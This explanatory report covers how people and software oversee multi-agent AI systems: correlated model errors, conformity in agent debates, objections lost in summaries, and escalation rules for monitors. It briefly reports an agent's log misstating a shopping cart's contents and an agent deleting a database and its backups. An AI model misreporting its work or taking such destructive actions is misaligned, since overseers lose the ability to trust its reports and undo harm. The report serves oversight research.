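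A display can be easier to use without making people more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to judge whether an agent had answered questions correctly. They were right in 35 of 48 cases with the ordinary log and 37 of 48 with a redesigned display, which listed each task's requirements, marked which ones the agent had met, and linked each requirement to the relevant screenshot. With the redesigned display, participants who found an error did so about 40 seconds faster, but when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

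The study is small, but the display's design may explain the result. Its check marks were based on the agent's own reasoning, so if that reasoning wrongly treated a requirement as met, the participant saw a green check mark. In an earlier test by the same researchers, an agent's log listed three items in a shopping cart that contained only two, and the participant believed the log.

A record should therefore draw on evidence from outside the agent wherever possible. The insurer's claims handler needs the photograph of the ceiling next to the statement that it must be replaced, and a payment record should come from the bank. Anthropic applies a similar principle to its classifier, which reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't sway it toward approval. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier performed worse when it also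 read the agent's explanations and the results of the commands.

Reviewers can protect themselves from a persuasive summary by forming their own view first. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that they record a judgement before they see the agent's. A handler who estimates the ceiling repair from the photograph will be surprised by a figure of $21,500, while one who sees the figure first may find it reasonable. This takes longer, so it suits the few decisions that matter most. (Showing reviewers where the agents disagreed is another way to direct their attention.)

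### Do human overseers mostly take the blame?

Some legal and policy scholars doubt that requiring human oversight does much good. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), argues that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies make faulty systems look safe and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm those systems cause. Crootof, Kaminski and Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), object that lawmakers often add a person to an automated process without working out that person's role.

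In the insurer example, blame could shift to the handler, who gets five minutes and a summary that reads "All checks complete", and approves the $21,500 payment. The insurer chose the time limit and the summary, but an investigator who reads the log will see the handler's name next to the payment and find that the handler reviewed and approved the claim.

The experiments support the first half of Green's argument, since reviewers missed most of the planted errors. Whether reviewers are then blamed depends on the organisation and the law, which the experiments didn't examine.

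Defenders of human oversight reply that most reviewers have never had the conditions they need to do the job well. Mitchell and colleagues, who draw on work by Sterz and others, argue that overseers need the competence to judge the work and a reason to do it well. Overseers shouldn't benefit from approving requests or have to meet targets for how many they process. Reid and colleagues add that overseers need the authority to stop an agent, withdraw its access and undo its actions, since a reviewer who can only approve is of little use. They also recommend keeping some of the work for people, so that people retain the skills to judge it.

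There is some evidence that reviewers can improve. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results from the first three tasks, they fixed 51% of hidden errors, up from 28%. A larger share of their checks were in the right place, though they didn't check more often. One participant said the results had made them suspect a trap, so part of the gain may be an effect of the experiment itself. None of these studies tested time, information, expertise and authority all together.

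The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Green would require an agency to show that human oversight works before relying on it, and planted-error tests are one way for an operator to show this. If reviewers with enough time and information still approve most of the dangerous actions, the operator shouldn't count the approval gate as a safeguard or hold the reviewers responsible for what passes through it.

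Some failures happen too fast for even the best reviewer to stop. The agent at PocketOS deleted a database and its backups in nine seconds. Bainbridge considered failures this fast in nuclear reactors and concluded that they require a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the system.

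## Why does disagreement among agents vanish before people see it?

Suppose the insurer's assessment agent doubts a repair bill that the other agents accept. A claims handler who learns of the doubt knows which part of the claim to check first. Often, though, the handler sees only agreement. The agents may all have made the same mistake, so none objected. Or one may have objected but then given way to the others, or the agent that summarised their work may have left the objection out.

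Any of these can leave the group in false consensus, agreeing on something wrong. *From Spark to Fire* (2026), a paper on how errors spread among agents, uses the term only when the share of agents that accept a false claim stays above a set level for several rounds.

### Agents that share a mistake

Suppose five agents answer the same question, each is wrong 20% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least three are wrong is 10 · 0.2³ · 0.8² + 5 · 0.2⁴ · 0.8 + 0.2⁵, or about 6%. If they always err on the same questions, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, as often as a single agent.

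*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a mathematical model of when groups of agents help, covers the cases between fully independent and fully shared errors. If all the agents succeed or fail together a fraction ρ of the time and otherwise err independently, the majority's error rate is 0.2ρ + 0.058(1 − ρ), or about 13% when ρ is one half. Adding agents reduces only the second term, so at the same ρ the majority of even a thousand agents would be wrong 10% of the time.

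Shared errors reduce the value of a unanimous answer even more. When five agents all agree on a yes-or-no question, they are wrong about 0.1% of the time if their errors are independent, but about 15% of the time if their errors have a correlation ρ of 0.5.

Real models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied over 350 models, mostly through their multiple-choice answers on two public leaderboards. On the leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

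An operator who buys the best model from each company may still not get independent opinions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on judging which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The paper calculates an effective number of independent judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Here r was 0.56, so the three models provided about as much independent evidence as 1.4 judges. At that correlation, even a hundred judges would provide less than 1.8 independent judges' worth of evidence.

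Adding weaker models made the group more independent but not more accurate. Eleven strong and weak judges were equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but their majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models.

A vote can also hide a right answer that some of the models gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. So when the majority was wrong, at least one model had voted for the right answer about nine times out of ten. Some of those votes were probably lucky guesses, and the count alone doesn't show which model to believe. But an operator who sees only the winning answer doesn't learn that the models disagreed.

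Mixing models helps to the extent that their errors differ. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) explains that the models then agree on right answers but give different wrong ones. Reid and colleagues recommend using different models and prompts, but they note that the AI Village agents that accepted an invented contact list already came from different companies.

### Giving way to the majority

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. People often repeated the wrong answer, although the right one was easy to see. Researchers have since run similar experiments on language models, using scripted messages instead of actors. Conformity bias is a model's tendency to adopt the view that most other agents express.

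In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) gave 11 models 3,299 reasoning questions, first alone and then after six scripted agents had answered. When all six gave the same wrong answer, the largest models from five families wrongly answered an average of 23.5% of the questions they had got right alone. The rate ranged from 10% for Llama 3.1 to 40% for Gemma 2. The average rose to 31% if the six agents had been right in earlier rounds.

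The models weren't simply copying the majority, though. In another test, the six agents gave the right answer after being wrong in earlier rounds. The models failed 47% of the questions they had got right alone, apparently because they discounted the group's answer after its earlier mistakes.

*Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines when small models conform to other participants' answers. They conformed more often when they had been unsure of their first answer and when the other participants sounded confident. Llama 3 also conformed more on subjects it knew less well. Its accuracy held up when the others gave wrong answers that differed from one another, so unanimity seems to matter more than just the presence of other opinions. In the models that conformed most, adding one participant with a different answer weakened the effect, even though that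 answer was also wrong.

Why models conform is less clear. Reid and colleagues suggest that companies train models to be agreeable to users, and that this carries over to other agents. But in experiments by Zhu and colleagues, models trained to follow instructions conformed less than the same models before that training. Zhu and colleagues suggest a simpler mechanism, that the model pays too much attention to an answer that recurs in its input.

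All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six current models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled the gap in ten sentences a hundred times to show which words it preferred. It then chose between two words, first alone and then after up to ten invented participants had all picked the word it had chosen less often.

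| Word the participants picked | Average shift towards it with ten participants |
|---|---|
| One of the model's own frequent choices | 49 percentage points |
| A word the model never wrote, close in meaning to its favourite | 30 points |
| A word the model never wrote, partly related in meaning | 24 points |
| A word the model never wrote, far in meaning | 0 points |

For the model's own frequent choices, a single participant caused a shift of 22 points, and the shift was hardly larger with ten participants than with five. With ten, it ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

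Several words can fit a gap in a sentence, so a model that changes its choice hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The results are therefore most relevant to questions of judgement, such as whether to patch a ceiling or replace it. The assessment agent probably wouldn't accept a bill of $2 million just because the other agents did. But $21,500 is plausible because it is one of the builder's own quotes, and the models in the study switched to plausible answers.

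### What happens in a real debate

Scripted agents never change their minds, unlike agents in a real discussion. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 tasks in which groups of open models, some of them small, exchanged answers over several rounds. Agents that started out right but in the minority failed to change the group's answer in 13.5% of cases and succeeded in 5.8%, so about 70% of correct minorities failed.

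In the second round, when the agents first see one another's answers, individual reasoning errors become rarer but premature agreement becomes more common. Premature agreement occurred in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones. Groups of seven agents failed about as often as groups of three, and they overrode correct minorities more often. The agents' stated confidence rose even when they were wrong.

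A long debate also makes agreement weaker evidence. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three agents that debated for twelve rounds were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, so an operator who sees three matching answers after such a debate has, in effect, one opinion. When each agent reconsidered its answer alone for twelve rounds, the three were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10 independent voters.

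### Silent dissent

When an agent switches to the majority's answer, its messages don't show what happened inside the model. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) investigated this using questions with an unstated middle step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to work out that the country is Spain, which nobody mentions. In the paper's illustration, the agent answers Madrid, three scripted agents all answer Rome, and the agent then has to answer again.

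Just before the second answer, the researchers applied a Jacobian lens, which estimates from a model's internal activity which words it is close to producing. They checked whether the original middle step, here Spain, was among the top 100 words in a vocabulary of at least 128,000. The score in the table is how often it appeared minus how often an unrelated control did, so zero means the test found no trace of the original step. They also repeated the test with the agent's first answer hidden from it.

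| Model | Gave in, first answer shown | Gave in, first answer hidden | Trace after giving in, shown | Trace after giving in, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

Some agents that gave in therefore still represented a step that led to their original answer. Being able to see that answer also made a large difference for Qwen3.5-4B, which gave in on 89% of questions when its earlier answer was hidden and 8% when it was shown. Software that shortens old conversations, as in the OpenClaw incident, could therefore unintentionally weaken an agent's resistance by removing its earlier answer. But Llama gave in less often when its answer was hidden, so showing agents their earlier answers does not reliably help every model. The researchers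 treat this comparison as exploratory because they had not preregistered a prediction.

The model may have worked out the middle step again from the question, so a trace of Spain doesn't mean that it still has Madrid as its answer. In the two Qwen models, artificially strengthening the middle step restored the original answer in up to 41% and 19% of attempts, compared with 8% and 9% for a control. It had no effect in Gemma and Llama.

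The experiment tested four fairly small open models only on facts they already knew, which were 3–9% of the question set. The scripted agents also repeated a single sentence word for word, which real agents rarely do. An operator can't yet use such traces to recover lost votes. When copies of each model debated freely, decisions based on the traces were no more accurate after the first exchange than those based on the stated answers.

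### Facts that disappear along the way

A discussion can also lose the facts behind an objection. This matters most when each agent holds a different piece of the evidence. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) presents 65 tasks in which the right decision depends on combining the agents' evidence. Psychologists first used this kind of test on groups of people. These tasks followed initial trials in which agents consistently failed.

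In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked individual facts through AI agents' discussions of 1,754 moral dilemmas and news issues. They split the background of each case into short statements and marked those whose omission could change a person's judgement. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting position of yes or no. After each of three rounds, a model checked which facts still appeared in the agents' answers.

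By the end of the discussion, between 22% and 72% of the critical facts no longer appeared in any agent's answer, depending on the model, the topic and how the agents were connected. The agents' positions had also moved closer together. Agents drop some facts whenever they rewrite an answer, so the researchers also ran a version without discussion. On the news issues, GPT-4.1 lost 19% of the critical facts without discussion and 68% with a full discussion.

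The facts that survived tended to be general. At the insurer, "the ceiling has water damage" would be more likely to survive than "the stain is about a metre wide", although only the second casts doubt on the bill. In 58% of the news cases and 65% of the moral dilemmas, another model judged that the remaining facts gave a misleading picture of the issue.

Instructing the agents to be stubborn preserved more disagreement but hardly any more facts. A mix of GPT, Gemini and Qwen models kept 60% of the critical facts on news issues, compared with 36% for a mix of GPT versions. The paper attributes this to diversity, but groups made up only of Gemini or only of Qwen kept even more, so the better result may come from the choice of models rather than their diversity.

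Some of the loss is harmless, since any useful conclusion is shorter than the discussion that led to it. The paper doesn't establish how much loss is acceptable, but it reports that groups misjudged 19% of a set of clear-cut moral cases that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts. The loss of facts is a likely reason, though this test doesn't separate its effect from the other effects of discussion.

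### When agents are right to change their answers

An agent must be able to change its answer to be useful in a discussion, but a model may follow the group almost as often when it is wrong as when it is right. In an experiment by Weng and colleagues, a large Qwen model corrected 56% of the questions it had got wrong alone when six scripted agents gave the right answer. When the agents gave a wrong answer, it followed them on 29% of the questions it had got right alone. A much smaller Qwen model followed the group 99% of the time when the group was right and 95% when it was wrong.

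Real debates can also be more likely to correct a wrong majority than to overturn a right one. In the debates run by Pitre and colleagues, about a third of the majorities that began wrong ended up right, while only 9% of those that began right ended up wrong. Five of the six sets of questions followed this pattern, and the gain was largest on medical questions. The exception was ethics, where discussion changed more majorities from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

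*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares two theories of debate that help explain the mixed results. In one, by Choi and co-authors, agents move towards their neighbours' average opinion, whether or not it is right. Support for the right answer can rise or fall in any one debate, but on average it doesn't change. If the five agents that each err 20% of the time debate this way until they all agree, they will agree on a wrong answer 20% of the time. A vote before the debate would have been wrong only 6% of the time.

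In the other theory, by Hu and co-authors, agents treat one another's answers as evidence about the question, and under certain conditions debate beats the first vote. The two theories differ on whether right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones. Right answers seem more likely to have this advantage when agents can check one another's claims. In the experiments by Pitre and colleagues, giving agents a search tool cut the failure rate from 75% to 36% on questions that required combining several facts, a larger effect than any change to the group's make-up.

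Some studies find that debate does little overall. In *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), where agents classified how arguments relate to one another, debate improved 249 answers and worsened 236. On balance, it helped when the first answer was uncertain and hurt when the first answer was confident. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that going from two agents to six raised accuracy on a mathematics test from 53.4% to 56.6%, but that further rounds of debate added little. Together, these results suggest keeping debate short and using it only when the first answer is uncertain.

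How a group reaches agreement also matters. *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) found that groups were more often right when the agents responded to one another's reasons and no single agent dominated. Some tasks don't need agreement at all. In *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement* (Wu and Ito, 2025), agents steering drones in a simulated disaster did better when they talked and then decided separately than when they voted. But the vote sent every drone to the same place, which would be a poor plan no matter how well the agents had discussed it.

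### The summary that reaches the reviewer

An objection that survives the discussion can still disappear when an agent summarises the result for a person. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) describes how summaries of conflicting reviews favour the majority view and suggest a consensus that doesn't exist.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well models represent people's opinions when summarising 1,000 of them at a time. The opinions were about tariffs and how AI has changed people's lives. Every model represented the views of people who considered themselves in the minority less well than everyone else's. The order of the opinions can also affect a summary, according to research cited in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026). In a multi-agent system, an objection's prominence may therefore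 depend partly on which agent finished first.

These studies used human opinions, and a summary of 1,000 opinions has to leave a lot out. An orchestrator that summarises four agents' findings may do better because it has room for all of them. But it also has to turn them into one recommendation, which can cause further loss. In *When Agents Disagree* (2026), an answer that a model blended from several agents' answers lost to a single model's answer in 82% of comparisons. Choosing the best of the agents' answers worked much better. A compromise can be worse than any of the views it combines. For example, if one agent would pay $2,150 for the ceiling and another $21,500, a payment of about $12,000 matches the cost of neither repair.

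Objections can get lost at each step, and the losses add up. Suppose the assessment agent spots 60 out of 100 inflated bills, sticks to its objection in 40 of those cases, and the summary mentions 25. The claims handler then gets a warning about only those 25, and the other 75 look just like correct bills. Saving each agent's answer before it sees the others' would at least show whether the agents missed the problem, dropped the objection in discussion, or raised an objection that the summary left out.

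## How can a minority view be shown to the people in charge?

For an objection to change a decision, an agent has to form it, keep it during the discussion and record it with its reasons. Software then has to pass it to a person who has time to check it. An operator can strengthen each of these steps, starting with the agents' first answers.

### Sealed first answers

The simplest measure is to store each agent's answer before it sees another's, so that the assessment agent's doubt about the $21,500 repair stays on record even if the agent later accepts the bill. The agents have to produce a first answer anyway, so this adds little work.

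Sealing preserves an objection but doesn't bring it into the discussion. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models the effect of agents keeping their dissent to themselves. An agent that does this may come to believe the answer it gives instead. Agents that see dissent reconsider, and on balance they move towards the right answer. In the model, discussion can overturn a wrong majority only if agents withhold dissent less often than a critical rate, c* = γ/(γ + a), where γ is the net rate at which agents correct themselves and a is the rate at which they come to believe an answer they have stated. If γ is 0.2 and a is 0.3, c* is 0.4, so a group with a wrong majority stays wrong if it withholds more than 40% of its dissent. Telling the agents not to withhold dissent made discussion more useful, and an operator can try this by adding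 a sentence to the agents' instructions.

Sealed answers also let the software record which agents changed position and why. *From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026) describes a system in which each agent keeps a history of its changes and uses a separate type of message to revise a position. The insurer's log could hold the old answer, the new one and the evidence for the change. If the assessment agent drops its objection because the builder reports rotten plaster, the change is based on new information. If it only writes "I agree with the other agents", the software should treat the objection as still open. An agent's stated reason may not be the real one, but software can at least check whether it cites evidence that the agent didn't have before.

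Wan and colleagues tracked how facts disappear from discussions. They suggest a shared list of evidence and caveats, with a check before the group settles on an answer. At the insurer, "the stain is about a metre wide" would stay on the list until an agent answered it.

### Mixed models and assigned critics

Sealed answers help only if some of them differ. *Preserving Disagreement* (Sela, 2026) tested whether using different models increases disagreement on policy questions with no single right answer. Seven agents each received a viewpoint, such as safety or practicality, read a debate about three options and ranked the options separately. Sela measured how strongly their first choices agreed, on a scale from 14% (as evenly split as possible) to 100% (unanimous). Replacing one shared model with seven different ones lowered average agreement from 70.9% to 46.1% on a child welfare question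 and from 46.0% to 22.9% on a housing question. On housing, the public housing option won 23 of 25 runs with the shared model but 12 of 35 with seven models, where rent control won 15.

Some of the added disagreement was of poor quality. A stronger model judged whether each agent had really reasoned from its assigned viewpoint. Only about a third of the pairs of viewpoints that ought to conflict produced a disagreement in which both agents had done so. Sela also gave more weight to agents that kept to their viewpoints. This reduced agreement further on child welfare but raised it slightly on housing, where the most faithful agents preferred the same option. It also changed the winner in 19 of the 35 housing runs. Sela recommends showing the result both with and without the weights. All seven models were small, and larger ones may keep to a viewpoint more reliably.

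Another approach is to assign one agent to object, as a devil's advocate does in a human group. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the weaknesses psychologists have found in this method. The assigned critic often doesn't believe the objection, and can't speak for a colleague who keeps a real doubt private.

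AI critics have similar problems. Prakash's system includes a "Challenger", and he warns that such an agent may soften its objections over several rounds or start making proposals instead. When he removed all the assigned roles, the results didn't get worse. An assigned critic may still find a weakness the others missed. But because it objects to everything, an objection alone isn't evidence of a problem, so the software should label its objections as assigned and leave them out of any count.

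### A minority report for the ceiling

The assessment agent's original note said only that full replacement "seems excessive", which leaves the claims handler to work out why. A more useful report would look like this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Claim in dispute | The storm damage requires a new ceiling, at $21,500. |
| Evidence against it | The photographs show one stain, about a metre wide. The builder's quote also offers a patch for $2,150, which the claim record omits. |
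| What the other agents checked | Policy cover, the builder's licence and the customer's history. None of them checked the size of the repair. |
| Consequence if the objection is right | We overpay by $19,350 and may not get it back. |
| Check that would settle it | Ask the builder whether the plaster around the stain is sound. If it is, a patch is enough. |
| Status | First recorded before discussion and not withdrawn. Payment on hold. |

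The third row matters because "all checks complete" suggests that three agents considered the repair and two approved it. The check is the most valuable part because a handler who knows nothing about the agents can use it to resolve the dispute with one phone call. It also includes the finding that would prove the objection wrong.

The report should link each fact to its source. *Beyond One User and One Model* (Wang and Kuang, 2026) proposes this for teams that use AI to analyse interviews, where every theme a model suggests would link to the quotations behind it. Here the links would open the photograph and the page of the quote that shows both prices. The report contains no confidence score, because "82% confident" would give the handler nothing to check.

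### The price of a full deliberation

Prakash's system ends each session with a "decision packet" that contains the chosen option, unresolved objections, a minority report, next steps and the conditions for reopening the decision. Four agents first submit private proposals. They then challenge and revise the options over one or more rounds and score them. If no option wins clearly and serious objections remain, a fixed series of tie-breaking rules chooses one. This happened in about half the sessions.

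Prakash compared the system with simpler methods on 45 tasks, using another model to score the results out of ten.

| Method | Tokens per task | Overall score | Evidence split between agents | Routine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 3,809 | 8.84 | 9.25 | 7.88 |
| Free debate among four agents | 9,458 | 7.75 | 9.03 | 8.58 |
| Structured deliberation | 237,565 | 8.24 | 9.56 | 5.39 |

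The deliberation used about 62 times as many tokens as a single agent and produced worse answers overall. It beat the single agent only on tasks where the agents had to combine different pieces of evidence, and that result is based on five tasks. An insurance claim with a policy, photographs and a customer history is more like those tasks than like a routine question. If the insurer used deliberation for one claim in fifty and a single agent for the rest, it would use about 2.2 times as many tokens as it would with a single agent for every claim.

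The system produced a minority report in 98% of cases. Software can therefore reliably get agents to write these reports, but this doesn't show that the objections were worth reading. On routine tasks, the agents invented disagreements about questions with clear answers. The single agent produced no minority reports, but it raised more objections per task than the deliberation (7.3 against 3.8) and identified more risks. For many decisions, asking one agent to list the main objections may be enough.

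### When should an objection reach a person?

A report that appears 98% of the time can't serve as an alarm, so the operator needs a rule for when to escalate a disputed action to a person. Suppose five agents review every action before it takes effect, and 2% of actions are bad. Each agent flags 60% of bad actions and 5% of good ones.

If the agents' errors are independent, the probability that all five miss a bad action is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. The probability that at least one flags a good action is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. Escalating on a single flag therefore catches 99% of bad actions, but sends about 24% of all actions to people (0.02 × 0.99 + 0.98 × 0.226). At the company whose forty agents take 1,200 actions an hour, that is 290 reviews an hour, enough work for 24 people. Requiring two flags cuts this to 48 reviews an hour, and requiring a majority cuts it to 18.

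Shared errors weaken all three rules. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) models these errors in groups of AI judges with a beta-binomial distribution. If flags follow the same model, the chance of a flag varies from one action to the next, so some bad actions look bad to nearly every agent and others to almost none. This chance follows a beta distribution with parameters ps and (1 − p)s, where p is the average flag rate, ρ is the correlation between agents' flags, and s = 1/ρ − 1. The table uses ρ = 0.5 for the five agents, slightly below the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured among three leading models.

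| Flags needed | Bad actions caught, independent errors | All actions sent to people, independent errors | Bad actions caught, shared errors | All actions sent to people, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | 24% | 83% | 12% |
| Two | 91% | 4% | 72% | 8% |
| Three (a majority) | 68% | 1.5% | 61% | 5% |

When errors are shared rather than independent, the one-flag rule lets through 17% of bad actions instead of 1%. The two-flag rule also catches fewer bad actions than it would with independent errors, and it sends people almost twice as many cases. Agreement becomes much weaker evidence, because only 23% of the actions that a majority flags are bad, down from 92%.

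How likely a lone flag is to be right depends on why the other agents stayed silent. With five independent reviewers, only about one lone flag in 130 concerns a bad action, because the other four would probably have noticed a real problem. If a check costs $5 of a handler's time and always finds the truth, a lone flag is worth checking only when more than about $650 is at stake. When exactly two reviewers flag an action, they are right 18% of the time, and the threshold drops to $28. If the reviewers tend to make the same errors, the others' silence is weaker evidence that the action is fine, and about one lone flag in 20 is right.

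At the insurer, only the assessment agent judges the repair from the photographs, so the lack of objections from the coverage and fraud agents is not evidence about the ceiling. The assessment agent's objection should count as the verdict of a single reviewer, which is right about 20% of the time at these rates. With $19,350 at stake, a $5 check saves about $3,800 on average. Under a rule that requires a second flag, the insurer would pay the bill. Counting flags suits agents that all do the same job, but a specialist's objection within its own field should be enough to escalate a large claim.

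The reasons behind a disagreement can also guide the next step. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) sorts cases by whether the agents' decisions agree and whether their reasoning does, then uses the result to choose whether to decide, inquire further or escalate. In a content moderation test, the cases where similar reasoning led to different decisions most closely matched those that divide people. If the insurer's agents disagree because they have seen different documents, the software can first let them exchange the documents. If they cite the same facts and still disagree, a person has to make the judgement.

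### Advice, veto or pause

An objection also needs to have some effect on the action before anyone answers it. The operator can give a dissenting agent one of three powers.

| Power | Effect of an objection | Cost if the objection is wrong | Risk if it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The action goes ahead unless a person steps in | Some reading time | Nobody reads it in time |
| Veto | Software cancels the action | A legitimate action is lost | The agents may try again in another form |
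| Automatic pause | Software holds the action until a person decides | A delay and a check | The person approves it anyway |

Advice works at the insurer only if a handler has to approve the payment before it goes out.

There is some evidence that a small minority can judge better than the majority. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) used 14 models to check other models' outputs. The checkers leaned towards approval and often passed invalid outputs. Across six systems whose outputs people had labelled, majority voting left a maximum error of 14.8%. When any four of the 14 could declare an output invalid, the maximum error fell to 2.8%. The experiment concerned labelling, where a mistaken veto only makes a statistic less accurate, but a mistaken veto on an action can cancel a good one. In the example with five reviewers, letting any single agent veto would cancel 23% of all good actions, while requiring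 two agents would cancel about 2%.

For payments, automatically pausing only the disputed action, as with the online shop's supervising agent, is usually better than a veto. The operator also has to decide in advance what happens if nobody answers. A ceiling payment can wait until morning, but an order to block a stolen card can't, so an objection to that order should be advice only, and a person can unblock the card later.

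### How people respond to disagreement

Even a well-timed objection helps only if the person can judge it. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 348 people make 50 predictions each with one, three or five AI advisers, all of them right 70% of the time. They predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. Participants answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. The table shows how often participants with five advisers switched to the majority's answer when their first answer was different.

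| Task | All five agreed | Four against one | Three against two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 65% | 42% | 28% |

A single dissenter clearly reduced switching in the second and third tasks. Participants' final answers were still more accurate than their first ones when the advisers split four to one, but not when they split three to two. Some participants wrote that disagreement confused them.

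The results for three advisers show both sides of this effect. In the income task, when participants were right and the majority was wrong, they kept their answer 60% of the time if one adviser dissented, but only 21% of the time if none did. When they were wrong and the majority was right, a dissenter cut the share who accepted the correction from 90% to 46%. The other two tasks showed the same pattern. Dissent therefore made people follow the majority less, whether or not it was right. (The researchers did not assign the splits at random, so the divided cases may also have been harder.)

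In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. An AI model gave an overall verdict, and some participants also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and from the technical details. To separate disagreement from accuracy, the researchers chose cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the two separate verdicts agreed.

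Seeing the two verdicts agree made people trust the overall verdict more. They followed it more often when it was right (80% of the time, up from 71%) but caught fewer of its errors (25%, down from 37.5%). Seeing the verdicts disagree had almost no effect. Participants had no particular reason to use disagreement, since it didn't predict errors in this experiment, and nobody told them what it meant. The errors they missed when the verdicts agreed are more worrying, because both verdicts came from the same model and their agreement was poor evidence.

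People can also rely on AI too little when agents disagree. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from two AI agents and failed to use good advice more often when the agents disagreed.

Adding a second person may help more than improving the display. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared two ways of combining people and AI on ten datasets. In one, a person saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. In the other, the person and the AI answered independently, and a second person broke the tie if they disagreed. The second method was more accurate, because people rarely changed their minds when the AI correctly contradicted them, whereas an independent second person tended to side with the AI when it was right. The insurer could do this for its largest claims, with a second handler who sees the documents but not the earlier answers. If the first handler and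 the agents disagree on 15% of those claims, the second handler would need to review only that 15%.

Whether dissent is real or assigned also affects the people in a group. Lee, Hwang and colleagues put 96 people into groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one outnumbered "junior". In one condition, an AI regularly posted its own counterarguments. In another, it also rephrased the junior's private objections and posted them as if they were its own. The AI's own counterarguments improved the atmosphere and made participants more satisfied. When the AI relayed the juniors' objections, juniors participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied.

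Wang and Kuang had argued that if software routinely raises disagreements, no individual has to suffer socially for doing so. The experiment partly supports this, as long as the software doesn't present a person's view as its own. For a claims team, this suggests letting agents raise objections openly and leaving handlers to put their names to their own. The study measured how people felt about the discussion, so it doesn't show whether real or assigned dissent leads to better decisions.

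### What the operator sees

Some products already display disagreement between models. *The Star Chamber* describes a tool that has several models review the same code and shows where they agree, where they disagree and which points only one of them raised. Perplexity's Model Council sends a question to three models, and a fourth writes a combined answer that marks the differences. According to *Perplexity launches Model Council to cross validate AI answers across top models*, the fourth model also resolves discrepancies where it can. A user may therefore never see a disagreement that the fourth model resolved wrongly, unless the original answers can be opened with one click.

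*ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026) describes an interface for discussions between a person and several models. A side panel lists the points of agreement and the open questions, and a map links each claim to its support. Twelve test users liked it and felt it helped them consider several perspectives, though one found the map harder to follow than the lists. The test didn't measure whether they made better decisions. A claims handler with five minutes probably needs the open question and its evidence more than a map of the whole discussion.

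The experiments suggest that the handler should see the photographs and the quote and enter a rough estimate before the insurer's screen shows a recommendation. This follows the advice of Mitchell and colleagues to judge first. Wang and Kuang cite supporting research in which early AI suggestions led people to look for confirmation, while later ones gave them a useful check. After the estimate, the screen would show the recommended payment with the minority report directly beside it, and buttons to pay, change the amount or ask the builder.

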